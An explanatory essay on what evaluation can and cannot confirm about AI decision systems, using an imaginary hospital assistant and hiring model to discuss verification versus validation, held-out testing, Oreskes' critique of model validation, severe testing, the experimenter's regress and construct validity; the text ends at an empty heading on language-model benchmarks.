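# Validating AI decision systems: what evaluation can and cannot confirm

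## What it means to validate an AI decision system

An AI decision system is software that uses a learned model to make or inform decisions about people, money, machines or research. A learned model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit examples, rather than a rule that a programmer wrote by hand. Banks use these systems to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to spot patients who are getting worse. Regulators or colleagues often tell people to validate such a system before relying on it. Validating a system means gathering evidence that it is fit for a stated use.

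How hard that advice is to follow depends on what the system produces. An imaginary hospital assistant, for example, might use a patient's record to produce a drug dose, a risk score for a serious infection and a written care plan. The dose comes from a formula, so a pharmacist with a calculator can check it in a minute. The infection score is a probability, so checking it requires the outcomes of many patients with similar scores; a single patient's outcome is not enough. The care plan has no single correct answer, since two good doctors would write different plans, so checking it takes judgement about what a good plan contains.

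A result is a single output for one patient, such as a dose or an infection score. The system is the software that produced that result and will produce thousands more.

### Building the system right, and building the right system

A specification is an exact statement of what counts as a correct output. For the dose, it might be 5 milligrams per kilogram of recorded body weight, rounded to the nearest 10 milligrams and capped at 400. A patient who weighs 70 kilograms should then get 350 milligrams. Verification means checking that a system or a result meets its specification, which here means entering weights and comparing the software's doses with the specified ones. But suppose the drug leaves the body through the kidneys and the rule doesn't account for kidney function. The software will pass every verification test and still give dangerous doses to patients with failing kidneys, a fault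 that validation is meant to catch.

Software engineers summarize verification as "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?" This wording comes from UC Irvine lecture slides, which take their definitions from a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm. The slides also formally define validation as a check, at the end of development, that software complies with its requirements. The question is a better definition, because software can comply perfectly with requirements that were wrong from the start, as the kidney case shows. NASA's software handbook therefore calls for validating the requirements themselves before the main work of building begins.

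*Validating and Verifying AI Systems* (Hand and Khan, 2020) describes the same contrast as finding the right question and finding the right answer to it. It splits the work into five checks: whether the objective is properly formulated, whether the software is free of bugs, whether the data represent the population, whether the system copes with anomalies and glitches, and whether it is accurate enough. The first check is awkward because it may involve no data, only a close reading of design documents, and Hand and Khan think it will often be impossible to guarantee a good answer. Their example is a hiring system that must not discriminate. There are several mutually incompatible definitions of discrimination, and someone has to pick one before any test can begin.

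The infection score raises a different difficulty because it isn't based on a rule like the dosing rule. Nobody can write down the correct probability for each patient. The developers instead supplied examples, which implicitly contain whatever they wanted from the model. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) write only that "some AI systems" can be verified against specifications and that some can be validated, in a draft technical specification on testing AI.

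In machine learning, "validation" often has a much narrower meaning, which is checking that a model's predictions are accurate on data set aside for the purpose. Hand and Khan would rather call this "evaluation". The ambiguity makes research on validating whole working systems harder to find. When Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues (2021) looked for such research for *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems*, a plain search for "machine learning" with "validation" returned a very large number of irrelevant papers about models alone. For the hospital, an accurate model is only one component of the system, along with the software that fetches the weight from the record, the screen that displays the score and the nurse who acts on it.

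Official definitions follow the broad sense. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, adopts an international standard's definition of validation as "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, this means that validation, unlike verification, requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's own needs. A developer in another country could verify the dosing software from its documents, but somebody who knows the ward has to help validate it. The terms are still unsettled, and NIST again asked the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation when it published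 a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

### Testing on held-out cases

Most of the evidence offered for a learned model comes from one procedure, which Sebastian Raschka describes in a tutorial. The developers take past cases whose outcomes they know and split them, often about 70 per cent to 30. They fit the model to the larger part, the training data, then run it on the smaller part, the test data, and count the wrong predictions. The share of wrong predictions is the error rate. With 10,000 past patients, the hospital's supplier might train on 7,000 and test on 3,000, with an alarm whenever a patient's infection score passes some threshold. If the alarm is wrong for 150 of the 3,000, the error rate is 5 per cent.

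That figure can mislead regardless of where the patients came from. If 150 of the 3,000 test patients developed the infection, a useless program that answered "no infection" for everybody would also be wrong 150 times. Hand and Khan point out that the error rate treats every kind of mistake as equally serious, which is often inappropriate, yet most assessments of diagnostic models use it.

Counting wrong predictions also requires a reference standard, which is the set of labels, the answer key or the expert judgement against which testers score outputs. The standard may itself be wrong. For the infection score, it would be the diagnoses in the old records, which omit infections that doctors missed. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, offer the detection of diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina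 as a favourable case, because the disease leaves visible signs and ophthalmologists supplied the labels. Even there, they list disagreement among graders as something still to assess. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* advises clinicians to grow suspicious when a supplier claims accuracy above 95 to 99 per cent, since clinical records are noisy and experts disagree. Such a figure may mean that information about the outcome has leaked into the inputs. The threshold is crude, since the program that always answers "no infection" reaches 95 per cent without any leak. But the reasoning is sound, because a model cannot agree almost perfectly with labels on which experts disagree unless something odd is going on.

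A test result also depends on which patients are in the test set. The target distribution is the mix of cases that the system will meet in use. A random split guarantees only that the test patients resemble the training patients, but the hospital wants to know how the system will perform on next winter's admissions. Hand and Khan note that random splitting assumes an unchanging population. They add that real data have often already been filtered. For example, a lender's records cover the people it accepted as customers, who are unlikely to represent everybody who will apply. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describes the split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends, but lists ways in which the resulting scores mislead. For instance, researchers who compete by repeatedly comparing models on the same public test set may end up with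 models that exploit its quirks.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

In measurement, reliability is how consistent results are when a measurement is repeated. In engineering, it is the probability that a thing operates without failure or, in the standard that NIST quotes, its ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. A ward scale that reads three kilograms heavy every morning is highly reliable in the measurement sense but not in the engineering sense if it is used for dosing, because the weight it gives is wrong every time.

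In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define reliability as engineers do in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They treat consistency as one part of it, alongside robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure and limits on the harm a failure does. They study agents, AI programs that carry out tasks over many steps. To measure consistency, they run the same task repeatedly, take the share of runs that succeed, *p*, and compute (2*p* − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time scores 1, the maximum, because the formula measures only repeatability and leaves correctness to other metrics. A high consistency score therefore doesn't show that an agent performs its tasks correctly. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that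 reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases while accuracy rose. The paper dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

Inconsistency is not always a fault either. The hospital assistant may write two different care plans from the same record, both of them good, but two different doses for the same record would be alarming.

### A sound system, a right result, a justified inference

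People apply the word "valid" to a system, to a single result and to the inference someone draws from a result. One of these can be valid when another is not, as three patients on the ward illustrate.

The first patient has an infection score of 4 per cent, and two days later she develops the infection. As Mukundan and colleagues point out, an unlikely outcome can follow a well-supported forecast. If about four of every hundred patients with that score develop the infection, the forecast was sound and she was one of the four.

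The next patient scores 80 per cent and does have the infection. But suppose the score depends on signs that his scan came from a portable X-ray machine, which staff use only for patients who already look very ill. The model is then right for a bad reason, and its scores will go wrong if the hospital buys a portable machine for every ward. Held-out testing would not have caught this, because the test patients came from the same hospital, where staff used the machine in the same way. Mukundan and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which pneumonia detection varied between hospitals and models could exploit information specific to one of them. *Detecting Spurious Correlations With Sanity Tests for Artificial Intelligence Guided Radiology Systems* proposes further tests for radiology software that has scored well on ordinary test data, to find systems that do well for the wrong reasons.

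The third patient has a low score, which is accurate because patients like him rarely develop the infection. They rarely develop it because doctors have always given them antibiotics early. A nurse sees the low score and concludes that he can do without antibiotics. The system is good and the result is right, but the nurse's inference is wrong and could kill him. Mukundan and colleagues make the general point that showing a model predicts outcomes accurately does not show that acting on its predictions will improve those outcomes. The claim that outcomes will improve is about the effects of a policy, so it needs separate evidence.

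Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular claim made from an output or a score. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, takes this view from educational testing, where theorists attach validity to a proposed interpretation and use of scores, not to the test itself. We cannot say whether the hospital assistant is valid until we specify what we want to conclude from its output. Reynolds also warns that an argument can have good evidence for each step without having good evidence for the whole. For example, one study might show that the score predicts infection in old records, and another that nurses respond quickly to alarms from a different product. Even if both studies were excellent, the hospital would still not know whether this score leads to earlier treatment on this ward.

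### Full and partial confirmation

Confirmation can be full, meaning the evidence leaves no possibility of error, or partial, meaning the evidence raises the support for a claim by a little or a lot. The official definition of validation doesn't specify which kind of confirmation it means, but NIST's 2025 outline says that many findings will be probabilistic and hold only for a time. It adds that some characteristics of systems built on large language models (the kind of model that would write the care plan) are "likely impossible to ascertain with complete certainty".

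Whether anyone can confirm an AI result depends on the result and the kind of confirmation. Unless she makes a mistake herself, the pharmacist can fully confirm that 350 milligrams follows from the formula and a weight of 70 kilograms, but this doesn't confirm that the scale was right or that the formula suits this patient. The infection score can be only partly confirmed. Each additional group of patients whose outcomes match their scores adds support, but cost limits how many groups can be studied, and logically no number of them could remove all doubt.

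Only part of the care plan can be checked against the record. A doctor can compare its factual statements with the record and may find, in an example from Mukundan and colleagues, that a "possible drug reaction" has become a "drug allergy". Such errors were common in earlier systems. In a study they cite of 100 emergency visits, summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023, contained invented material in 42 per cent of cases and left out something clinically relevant in 47 per cent, though the average potential harm was low. A plan with no such errors may still not be a good one, and evidence on that can accumulate only once people agree on what counts as good.

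Much confusion comes from treating the two kinds of confirmation as one. A sceptic moves from "nobody can fully confirm this" to "nobody can confirm this", and a salesman moves from "this passed validation" to "this is correct". A hospital that wants to avoid both mistakes has several questions to answer. Does the infection score track infection, or something that merely appears beside it in the records? How many test patients are enough, and what can the hospital learn from them about patients unlike them? If the assistant has been right a thousand times, how confident can staff be that it is right about a particular patient? Which of its outputs can staff check on the spot without trusting it, and could anyone prove that it will never return a lethal dose? What would count as evidence for a care plan that another good doctor would have written differently? Given the answers, what is it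 reasonable to demand before anyone relies on the system?

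## Why agreement with observations never proves a model right

The best-known argument that nobody can fully confirm a model comes from the earth sciences. By the early 1990s, researchers were using computer models to predict how radioactive waste would behave in a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, and many described their models as "verified" or "validated". In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) replied that it is impossible to verify or validate a model of a natural system. They used both words more strictly than engineers do. They took verifying a model to mean establishing that it is true, and they objected to official definitions under which a validated model reflects how the real world behaves.

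They mention AI only once, adding that "many biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models" can doubtless never be verified either. They don't argue for this, but their reasoning easily extends to AI. The developers of a learned model compare its outputs with recorded cases, find that they match, and draw conclusions about cases not yet recorded.

### The argument, premise by premise

Oreskes and colleagues argue that people can demonstrate the truth of a statement only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where truth depends on the meanings of the symbols and not on measurement. They illustrate an open system with the statement "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the author is out because her mother has died. Her statement was sincere but incomplete. Models are incomplete in the same way. A groundwater model depends on how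 easily water moves through the rock at every point, but nobody can drill everywhere, and drilling closely enough might even change the flow.

This claim is logically imprecise. If one statement entails another and the first is true, the second is also true, whatever kind of system they describe. But the example shows that outside mathematics people are seldom justified in claiming that one statement entails another, which is enough for the argument. In the imaginary hospital, even a correctly calculated dose suits the patient only if the scale, the medical record and the theory about the drug are also right.

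Philosophers call these extra inputs and assumptions auxiliary hypotheses. They make a failed prediction hard to interpret, because the fault may lie in the model, an input or the observation. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, describes researchers who re-analysed a model for two months before they found that the model was not at fault and they had misinterpreted the data. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe a similar difficulty in machine learning. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did badly. Such outcomes may be unpredictable, but the low scores could also be due to a small sample or to data that left out something important. The scores support the conclusion that the outcomes are unpredictable only once somebody has ruled out those other explanations.

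A successful prediction raises a different problem, because a false model can also predict correctly. Suppose the friend finds the author at home, working on the paper, and concludes that it is raining. The friend could be wrong, because the author may have decided to work on the paper even though the sun was out. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. A modeller makes it by inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true. The infection score's alarms agree with the diagnoses in the old records, as they would if the score tracked infection. But they would also agree if the score responded to the portable X-ray machine, which staff use for patients who already look very ill.

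More than one model can fit the same data, which philosophers call underdetermination. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of related animals in Africa and South America, which were early evidence that the continents had drifted apart, though geologists thought vanished land bridges explained them equally well. They argue that people can choose between equally well-fitting models only on grounds such as simplicity, elegance or political preference, but if the models are tied only on the data collected so far, new evidence may also decide between them, as it eventually did for continental drift. A hospital can often get such evidence by collecting cases on which the models disagree, such as patients scanned on a different machine, though some hidden attributes can't be determined however much data it collects.

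Errors can also cancel out. For example, the ward's scale might read three kilograms heavy while somebody has typed 4.8 milligrams per kilogram into the dosing software instead of 5. A patient of 72 kilograms registers as 75 and gets 360 milligrams, which is the right dose. A child of 12 kilograms registers as 15 and gets 70 milligrams after rounding, when the right dose is 60. If an engineer repairs the scale, the first patient's dose becomes wrong too. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, points out that cancelling errors are sometimes harmless, and that a modeller may even rely on them. Weather forecasters, for instance, correct the known biases of their models after each run. Cancelling errors are dangerous when nobody knows about them and they stop cancelling as conditions change.

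The remaining premise is that a model that fits the past may fail in the future. Much as AI developers split data into training and test sets, hydrologists tuned a model on one part of the record and compared it with the other part, which they called verification. Oreskes and colleagues objected that the comparison usually went badly and the modellers then adjusted the model again, so the supposed check became more tuning. Developers who never tune on their test data avoid that problem, but their models may still fail on future data. A review of five follow-up studies looked at groundwater models that had fitted past data well, and found that none had predicted the future accurately. Some rested on a wrong picture of the system, and in other cases the modellers had failed to anticipate changes such as a shift in climate. Five studies are few, but many modellers still treat a good fit as strong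 evidence. In a survey that Eker (2019) describes, 41 per cent of practitioners thought that a match with past data strongly indicates predictive power.

### Hume's problem, and bridges and medicines

The worry about the future goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who asked what justifies drawing conclusions about things we have not observed from things we have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* presents his answer as a dilemma between two kinds of argument. A demonstrative argument, such as a proof, cannot justify these conclusions because, as Hume writes in a passage quoted there, "it implies no contradiction that the course of nature may change". A probable argument, one from experience, might rest on the fact that nature has been regular so far. But that helps only if past regularity is a guide to the future, which is what the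 argument was supposed to establish. Hume called this "going in a circle" (quoted in Skillful Reasoning's *Hume's Problem of Induction*).

No amount of test data can solve Hume's problem of induction, because all of the data is from the past by the time the hospital relies on it. But the problem affects every inference from experience, so it gives the hospital no more reason to distrust the infection score than to distrust a thermometer.

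Oreskes and colleagues, whose argument comes from the earth sciences, conclude that nobody can ever verify a scientific hypothesis of any kind. That includes hypotheses about bridges and medicines, which people sensibly use every day. An engineer cannot prove that a bridge will stand next year, and a drug trial leaves some doubt about the next patient. Anyone who uses the argument to reject AI systems in particular therefore needs a further reason. There may well be one, because engineers understand a good deal about why steel bends and can build in a safety margin, while nobody may be able to explain why a learned model gave one patient a score of 80 per cent. But this is a difference in the strength of the evidence, and it has to be argued case by case.

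### How support grows

Oreskes and colleagues argue that agreement with observations can only partly confirm a model. Confirmation is "a matter of degree", and it grows with the number and diversity of the observations that agree with the model. They object that the language of validation implies a yes-or-no answer and encourages modellers to claim a positive result. They would rather describe a model's performance as excellent, good, fair or poor, because those words prompt a listener to ask by what standard.

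Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. Suppose the hospital begins 50 per cent sure that its infection model is sound. If the model is unsound, it has some ordinary fault that each test has an even chance of exposing, independently of the other tests. A sound model always passes. After *n* passed tests, the probability that the model is sound is

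0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5ⁿ).

One pass raises the probability that the model is right to 67 per cent, and ten passes raise it to 99.9 per cent. The probability never reaches 100 per cent because a faulty model always has some chance, however small, of passing every test.

Now suppose the hospital also takes the portable X-ray machine seriously. It gives 40 per cent to an ordinary fault and 10 per cent to the possibility that the model is merely recognising the machine. Such a model passes every test at this hospital, where staff always use the machine in the same way. The probability that the model is sound becomes

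0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1).

| Tests passed | Sound, if only ordinary faults are possible | Sound, if the model may be recognising the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 63% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 83% |
| Limit | 100%, never reached | 83.3%, never reached |

Underdetermination limits how high the figures in the right-hand column can go. Another thousand tests at the same hospital would leave the figure at 83 per cent, but a single test under different conditions could raise it. Suppose a second hospital uses portable machines for every patient, so that a model that merely recognised the machine would fail there 19 times out of 20. One pass at that hospital would raise the figure to 99 per cent.

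The starting percentages are invented, and real testers seldom know what theirs should be. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, instead asks whether the test would probably have exposed the claim as false if it were false. Passing such a severe test is good evidence for the claim, but passing is no evidence if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2019) distinguishes the goal of well-tested claims from that of highly probable ones. If a hospital director is 99 per cent sure of the model before anyone has tried it, she considers the claim highly probable, but it is still untested.

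Mayo describes a case at Duke University, where over 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials that promised chemotherapy chosen by a prediction model. The researchers had tested the model on held-out data. But according to a student who raised the alarm, they had removed over half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. When two outside researchers, Baggerly and Coombes, applied the same methods but kept the training and test data apart, the model's predictions were no better than chance. The predictions had agreed with the data in the original test, but a useless model would have passed that test too.

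Severity makes the same difference in the Bayesian example. If a faulty model would pass a lenient test 95 per cent of the time, ten passes raise a 50 per cent belief that the model is right to only 63 per cent. A single pass on a test that a faulty model would pass 5 per cent of the time raises it to 95 per cent. But it is hard to know how likely a faulty model was to fail, since that depends on the fault. Testers who have never thought of the X-ray machine will overrate the severity of a test at their own hospital.

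### Truth and fitness for use

Many people who validate models aren't trying to prove them true. Rykiel, an ecologist, uses "validate" to mean showing that a model is fit for a stated use, judged by performance criteria set beforehand. He adds that dictionaries list "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, so swapping one for the other doesn't make a claim more modest. He also defends giving a yes-or-no answer, because a model either meets the stated criteria under the stated conditions or it doesn't. If the conditions change, the model needs validating again.

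This is a good reply to the complaint about language, but it does not solve the problem of induction. Suppose the hospital requires the alarm to catch nine infections in ten. The alarm either met that requirement last winter or did not, but the evidence that it will do so next winter can only be stronger or weaker.

Some models are useful even though they are known from the outset to be false. Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, discusses a simulation of the beech forests that once covered central Europe. It divides the forest into a grid with four layers of height in each cell, though no ecologist thinks a real forest is built like that. But it reproduces the patchwork of old and young trees seen in natural forests, and a local cycle of growth and decay, neither of which was written into its rules. Ecologists therefore regard it as at least partly validated. According to Weisberg,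 they are confirming a hypothesis about how the model relates to the world, which can be true even though the model is a crude picture of a forest.

Parker argues that calling a model "confirmed" can lead people to trust results that the evidence doesn't cover, so evaluators should ask whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. She distinguishes a model that succeeds on one occasion from one that is very likely to succeed in a given type of use. That likelihood depends on the model, the people using it, their methods and the circumstances. For example, an infection score might be adequate for deciding which patients a nurse sees first but not for deciding who can go without antibiotics.

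A claim that a model is adequate is more modest than a claim that it is true, and easier to test. Evaluators can try the model on a sample of its intended uses. When that is impossible, as with a model of how radioactive material would spread from a particular reactor, they can test it on other materials in other places and consider how closely those places resemble the reactor's surroundings. Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether the model is adequate, which Parker regards as an unfortunate limit on what people know, not a flaw in her approach.

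Official usage has partly followed the critics. The National Research Council's *Models in Environmental Regulatory Decision Making* (2007) prefers "evaluation", a term it takes from a 1998 paper by Oreskes, and warns that some of the older terms suggest a single act of approval. Some hydrologists had already said they wanted only "engineering confidence" in their models, rather than certainty. Oreskes and colleagues quote them, call this commendably honest, and remark that the public would react to it very differently than to claims about "verified" models.

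### Trusting the process

A nurse reading an infection score needs to know whether to believe it, but she cannot follow the calculation. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is justified. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain that this happens when people lack access to the steps and cannot check them all. A programmer who understands the hardware can account for every step of a program that prints "hello world", but no human can do so for a large simulation. If justifying a result required checking every step, most results of computational science would be unjustified.

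Durán and Formanek reject that requirement. According to their theory, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing a result if it came from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. They name four sources of evidence that a process is reliable: verification and validation, robustness analysis (checking whether the results survive changes in the assumptions), the history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Since validation is one of these sources, the theory cannot replace validation, but it does explain why a hospital that has validated its model well can be justified in believing results that nobody can trace.

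Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that this leaves out the person who forms the belief. They worked with a project at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and elsewhere that is developing a robot to explore places contaminated with radiation. When its screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that a door is certainly there, while an operator who knows the software's limits will be more careful. Both see the same output, but only the operator forms a belief from it in a reliable way. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the stakes, which are very high when a police officer is reading a radiation map. Since the officer cannot assess software to which hundreds of developers may have contributed, they want independent certifiers with access to the main design choices to assess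 it.

These improvements make one difficulty clearer. A process may be reliable without anyone knowing it, but Schmidt and Blatt insist that responsible users need reasons to think it is reliable, and those reasons need a source.

### The experimenter's regress

Checking whether a process gives right answers means comparing them with the right ones, which must come from another reliable process. The sociologists Harry Collins and Trevor Pinch popularised this circular problem as the "experimenter's regress" in their 1993 book *The Golem*. Scientists can tell that a new instrument works only if they know it gives the correct result, but they can tell which result is correct only if they know the instrument works.

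Blunt (2025), in *Golem.AI*, finds two versions of the circle in AI decision systems. In the simpler one, developers train a system on loan officers' past decisions and then score it by how well it agrees with loan officers. If the officers discriminated, a system that discriminates in the same way scores well. In the other, developers want the system to decide better than people do, so human decisions can no longer serve as the standard, and it is unclear what should replace them. According to Collins and Pinch, scientists get out of the circle by debating and provisionally agreeing on what counts as a valid result. Blunt thinks AI decision systems may need the same treatment, with public scrutiny and democratic oversight.

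Blunt lists lending and medical treatment with hiring and sentencing as decisions that mostly lack an objective standard, but some forecasts used in lending and treatment can be checked against facts. A borrower repays or defaults, and a laboratory can often grow the bacteria from an infected patient's blood. These facts provide a check on a forecast of default or infection that is independent of the model that made it, although they do not settle what a bank or a doctor ought to do.

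Mayo illustrates such checks with her own weight. Before a trip abroad, she weighs herself on three different scales, which nearly agree. All three register the extra three pounds when she picks up three copies of a one-pound book. When she returns, all three show a gain of at least four pounds. Any one scale might be wrong, but it would be a preposterous coincidence if all three were accurate for the books and misleading about her. The conclusion that she gained weight is more secure than any single reading, so an argument can be stronger than its weakest premise.

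Testers can break the regress for an AI system in the same two ways. They can use cases whose answers they already know, or compare the system with a second method that can go wrong only for different reasons. The pharmacist can work out a hundred doses by hand. For a forecast, waiting may be enough; Parker notes that a prediction of tomorrow's wind power can be tested tomorrow. The hospital can compare infection scores with blood cultures, which miss some infections but don't depend on the X-ray machine. Diagnoses by the doctors whose records trained the model are a much poorer check, because the model may have learned to miss the same infections they did.

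A scale cannot tell whether it is weighing a book of known weight or a returning traveller, and Mayo compares the suspicion that it might to believing in a demon that reads her mind. But a learned model may do well on the cases whose answers the testers know and badly on all the others if the known cases were among its training examples. Known answers therefore stop the regress only if the developers have kept them out of the training data.

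No laboratory culture will show whether the written care plan is right. Evaluators can rely only on the kind of provisional agreement among doctors that Collins and Pinch describe, and another group of doctors might agree on something else.

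## Whether the score measures what is claimed

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property its users say it measures. A laboratory can check an infection score against blood cultures, which show whether bacteria grow. Many other scores are meant to measure properties that have no such laboratory test, such as an employee's diligence or a language model's ability to reason.

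### Measuring what nobody can observe

Psychologists worked on this problem in the early 1950s, when a committee of the American Psychological Association was deciding what publishers should investigate before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as a postulated attribute of people that we assume their test performance reflects. Some tests don't need a construct. If a block puzzle predicts who will do well in a factory job, the employer doesn't need to know what the puzzle measures. Construct validity matters when no available measurement fully defines the quality that people care about.

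Suppose students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when told they have failed. Ambition becomes a poor explanation if the scores also correlate with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class.

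Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network. The network gives the construct its meaning, so people with different theories of the construct cannot rely on the same validation. If one psychologist counts only open assaults as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggression may convince the first that it doesn't. Even when everyone accepts the network and its predictions come true, the construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". The earth scientists reached the same conclusion about models four decades later.

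Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two main threats to construct validity. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or its scores may depend on something irrelevant. For example, poor readers who know the science lose marks on a science test with long, hard-to-read questions, and people who don't know it gain marks if the questions contain accidental clues.

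AI systems are good at finding accidental clues. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to detect hip fractures from X-rays. Given one image with a fracture and one without, it scored the fractured hip higher 78 per cent of the time. When the researchers compared only patients who were alike in age, sex, body mass, pain and recent falls, the figure dropped to 67 per cent. When they also matched details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order, it dropped to 52 per cent, about as good as tossing a coin. The score apparently reflected differences between patients and scanners far more than it reflected fractures.

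Cronbach and Meehl wrote that one validates "only a principle for making inferences", not a test. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) develops this idea into a method. The tester writes out the argument from people's responses to the proposed interpretation or use of their scores, stating every inference and assumption, and then checks whether the argument is complete and each part is plausible. According to Kane, more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but need more support, and evidence for an interpretation doesn't justify a use based on it.

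Kane and Messick both count the consequences of using a score as part of its validation. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then refers to two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it in a certain way. This disagreement is largely about terminology, and an employer who rejects people based on a score has to answer both questions either way.

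### From a forecast to a rejection

Mukundan and colleagues imagine an employer with a model that predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year. The model performed well on records of people hired under the old recruitment process. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer proposes to reject low-scoring applicants automatically. The argument for doing so has five steps.

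| Step | What the employer assumes | Evidence the step needs |
|---|---|---|
| From records to retention | The records show who stayed | A definition that separates resignations, dismissals and incomplete follow-up |
| From past employees to all applicants | People the firm never hired would have behaved like those it did | Results from a wider range of applicants, or a good reason why past selection doesn't matter |
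| From applicants in general to this one | She resembles the people with similar records | A justified comparison group, and a chance for her to say what the records leave out |
| From retention to diligence | People leave because they lack diligence | Evidence that separates diligence from working conditions and outside offers |
| From a low score to rejection | Rejecting low scorers improves recruitment | A forward-looking trial of the policy, compared with alternatives such as a validated test of job tasks |

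The model's good record supports a forecast about people like those the firm used to hire, but it doesn't justify inferring diligence from that forecast, since a diligent person may leave because of an unbearable manager or better pay elsewhere. Mukundan and colleagues would require the employer to withdraw the claim about diligence, including from the reasons it gives applicants, and to suspend automatic rejection until it has evidence for the other steps in its argument. They would record this in a document they call a Validity Case.

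An employer that only wants to reduce turnover can reasonably drop the claim about diligence, which puts the model in the same position as the block puzzle. But it still has to show that the forecast works for people it would never have hired before, and that rejecting low scorers benefits the firm. Going back to interviews would not remove the burden, because interviews need validation too.

### Why more records would not help

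It might seem that the employer could settle the question about diligence by collecting more records. Mukundan and colleagues use a short formula to show why it can't. Let *o* stand for everything the employer observes, including who left, and let *z* stand for the hidden quality, here whether someone is diligent. The records reveal p(*o*), how often each observation occurs. A theory about diligence supplies q(*z* | *o*), the probability of each hidden state given what the employer observed. Together they give a complete account of both:

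p_q(*o*, *z*) = p(*o*) × q(*z* | *o*)

For each observation, the probabilities in q must add up to 1. Summing the complete account over all values of *z* therefore gives p(*o*), whichever theory the employer started with, so infinitely many theories fit the records equally well.

Suppose 40 of every 100 employees leave within a year. On one theory, 36 of those 40 lack diligence, while on a rival theory only 4 do. Both theories fit the employer's records, because the records don't include diligence. With a million records the employer would know the 40 per cent figure very precisely but still couldn't tell which theory was right. Publishing the model's code wouldn't help either, since the code shows how the model forecasts leaving and contains no information about why people leave.

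Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when no amount of the available kind of data could determine it. Mukundan and colleagues give epidemics as an example. A thousand recorded cases might mean 2,000 infections of which doctors detected half, or 10,000 of which they detected a tenth. Counting recorded cases more carefully cannot show which is true, but testing a random sample of the population could. Resolving such a problem requires a different kind of evidence, or a well-supported assumption that rules out some of the possible explanations.

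The formula holds for any hidden quantity if nothing restricts q, so it cannot by itself show that diligence is harder to measure than an infection. Mukundan and colleagues accept that suitable restrictions can make a quantity identifiable. But those restrictions need good grounds, which have to come from something like Cronbach and Meehl's network of established laws.

In Mukundan and colleagues' favourable case, diabetic retinopathy, there are strong grounds for thinking the score measures the disease, because nobody could seriously argue that the visible damage to the retina is unrelated to it. No comparable body of knowledge connects leaving a job with being lazy. A 2016 study that they cite found that software correctly classified a high proportion of both diseased and healthy eyes, judged by ophthalmologists' labels. That is good evidence that the software detects retinopathy serious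 enough for referral. The claim that it should guide referrals in a particular clinic is about use and needs its own evidence.

Mukundan and colleagues suggest asking whether the same action would be justified under every theory that the evidence leaves open. If it would, nobody needs to choose between the theories. An employer can sensibly ask departing employees about their working conditions whichever theory is true, but an employer who tells an applicant that she lacks diligence is relying on one particular theory.

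### What benchmarks of language models measure

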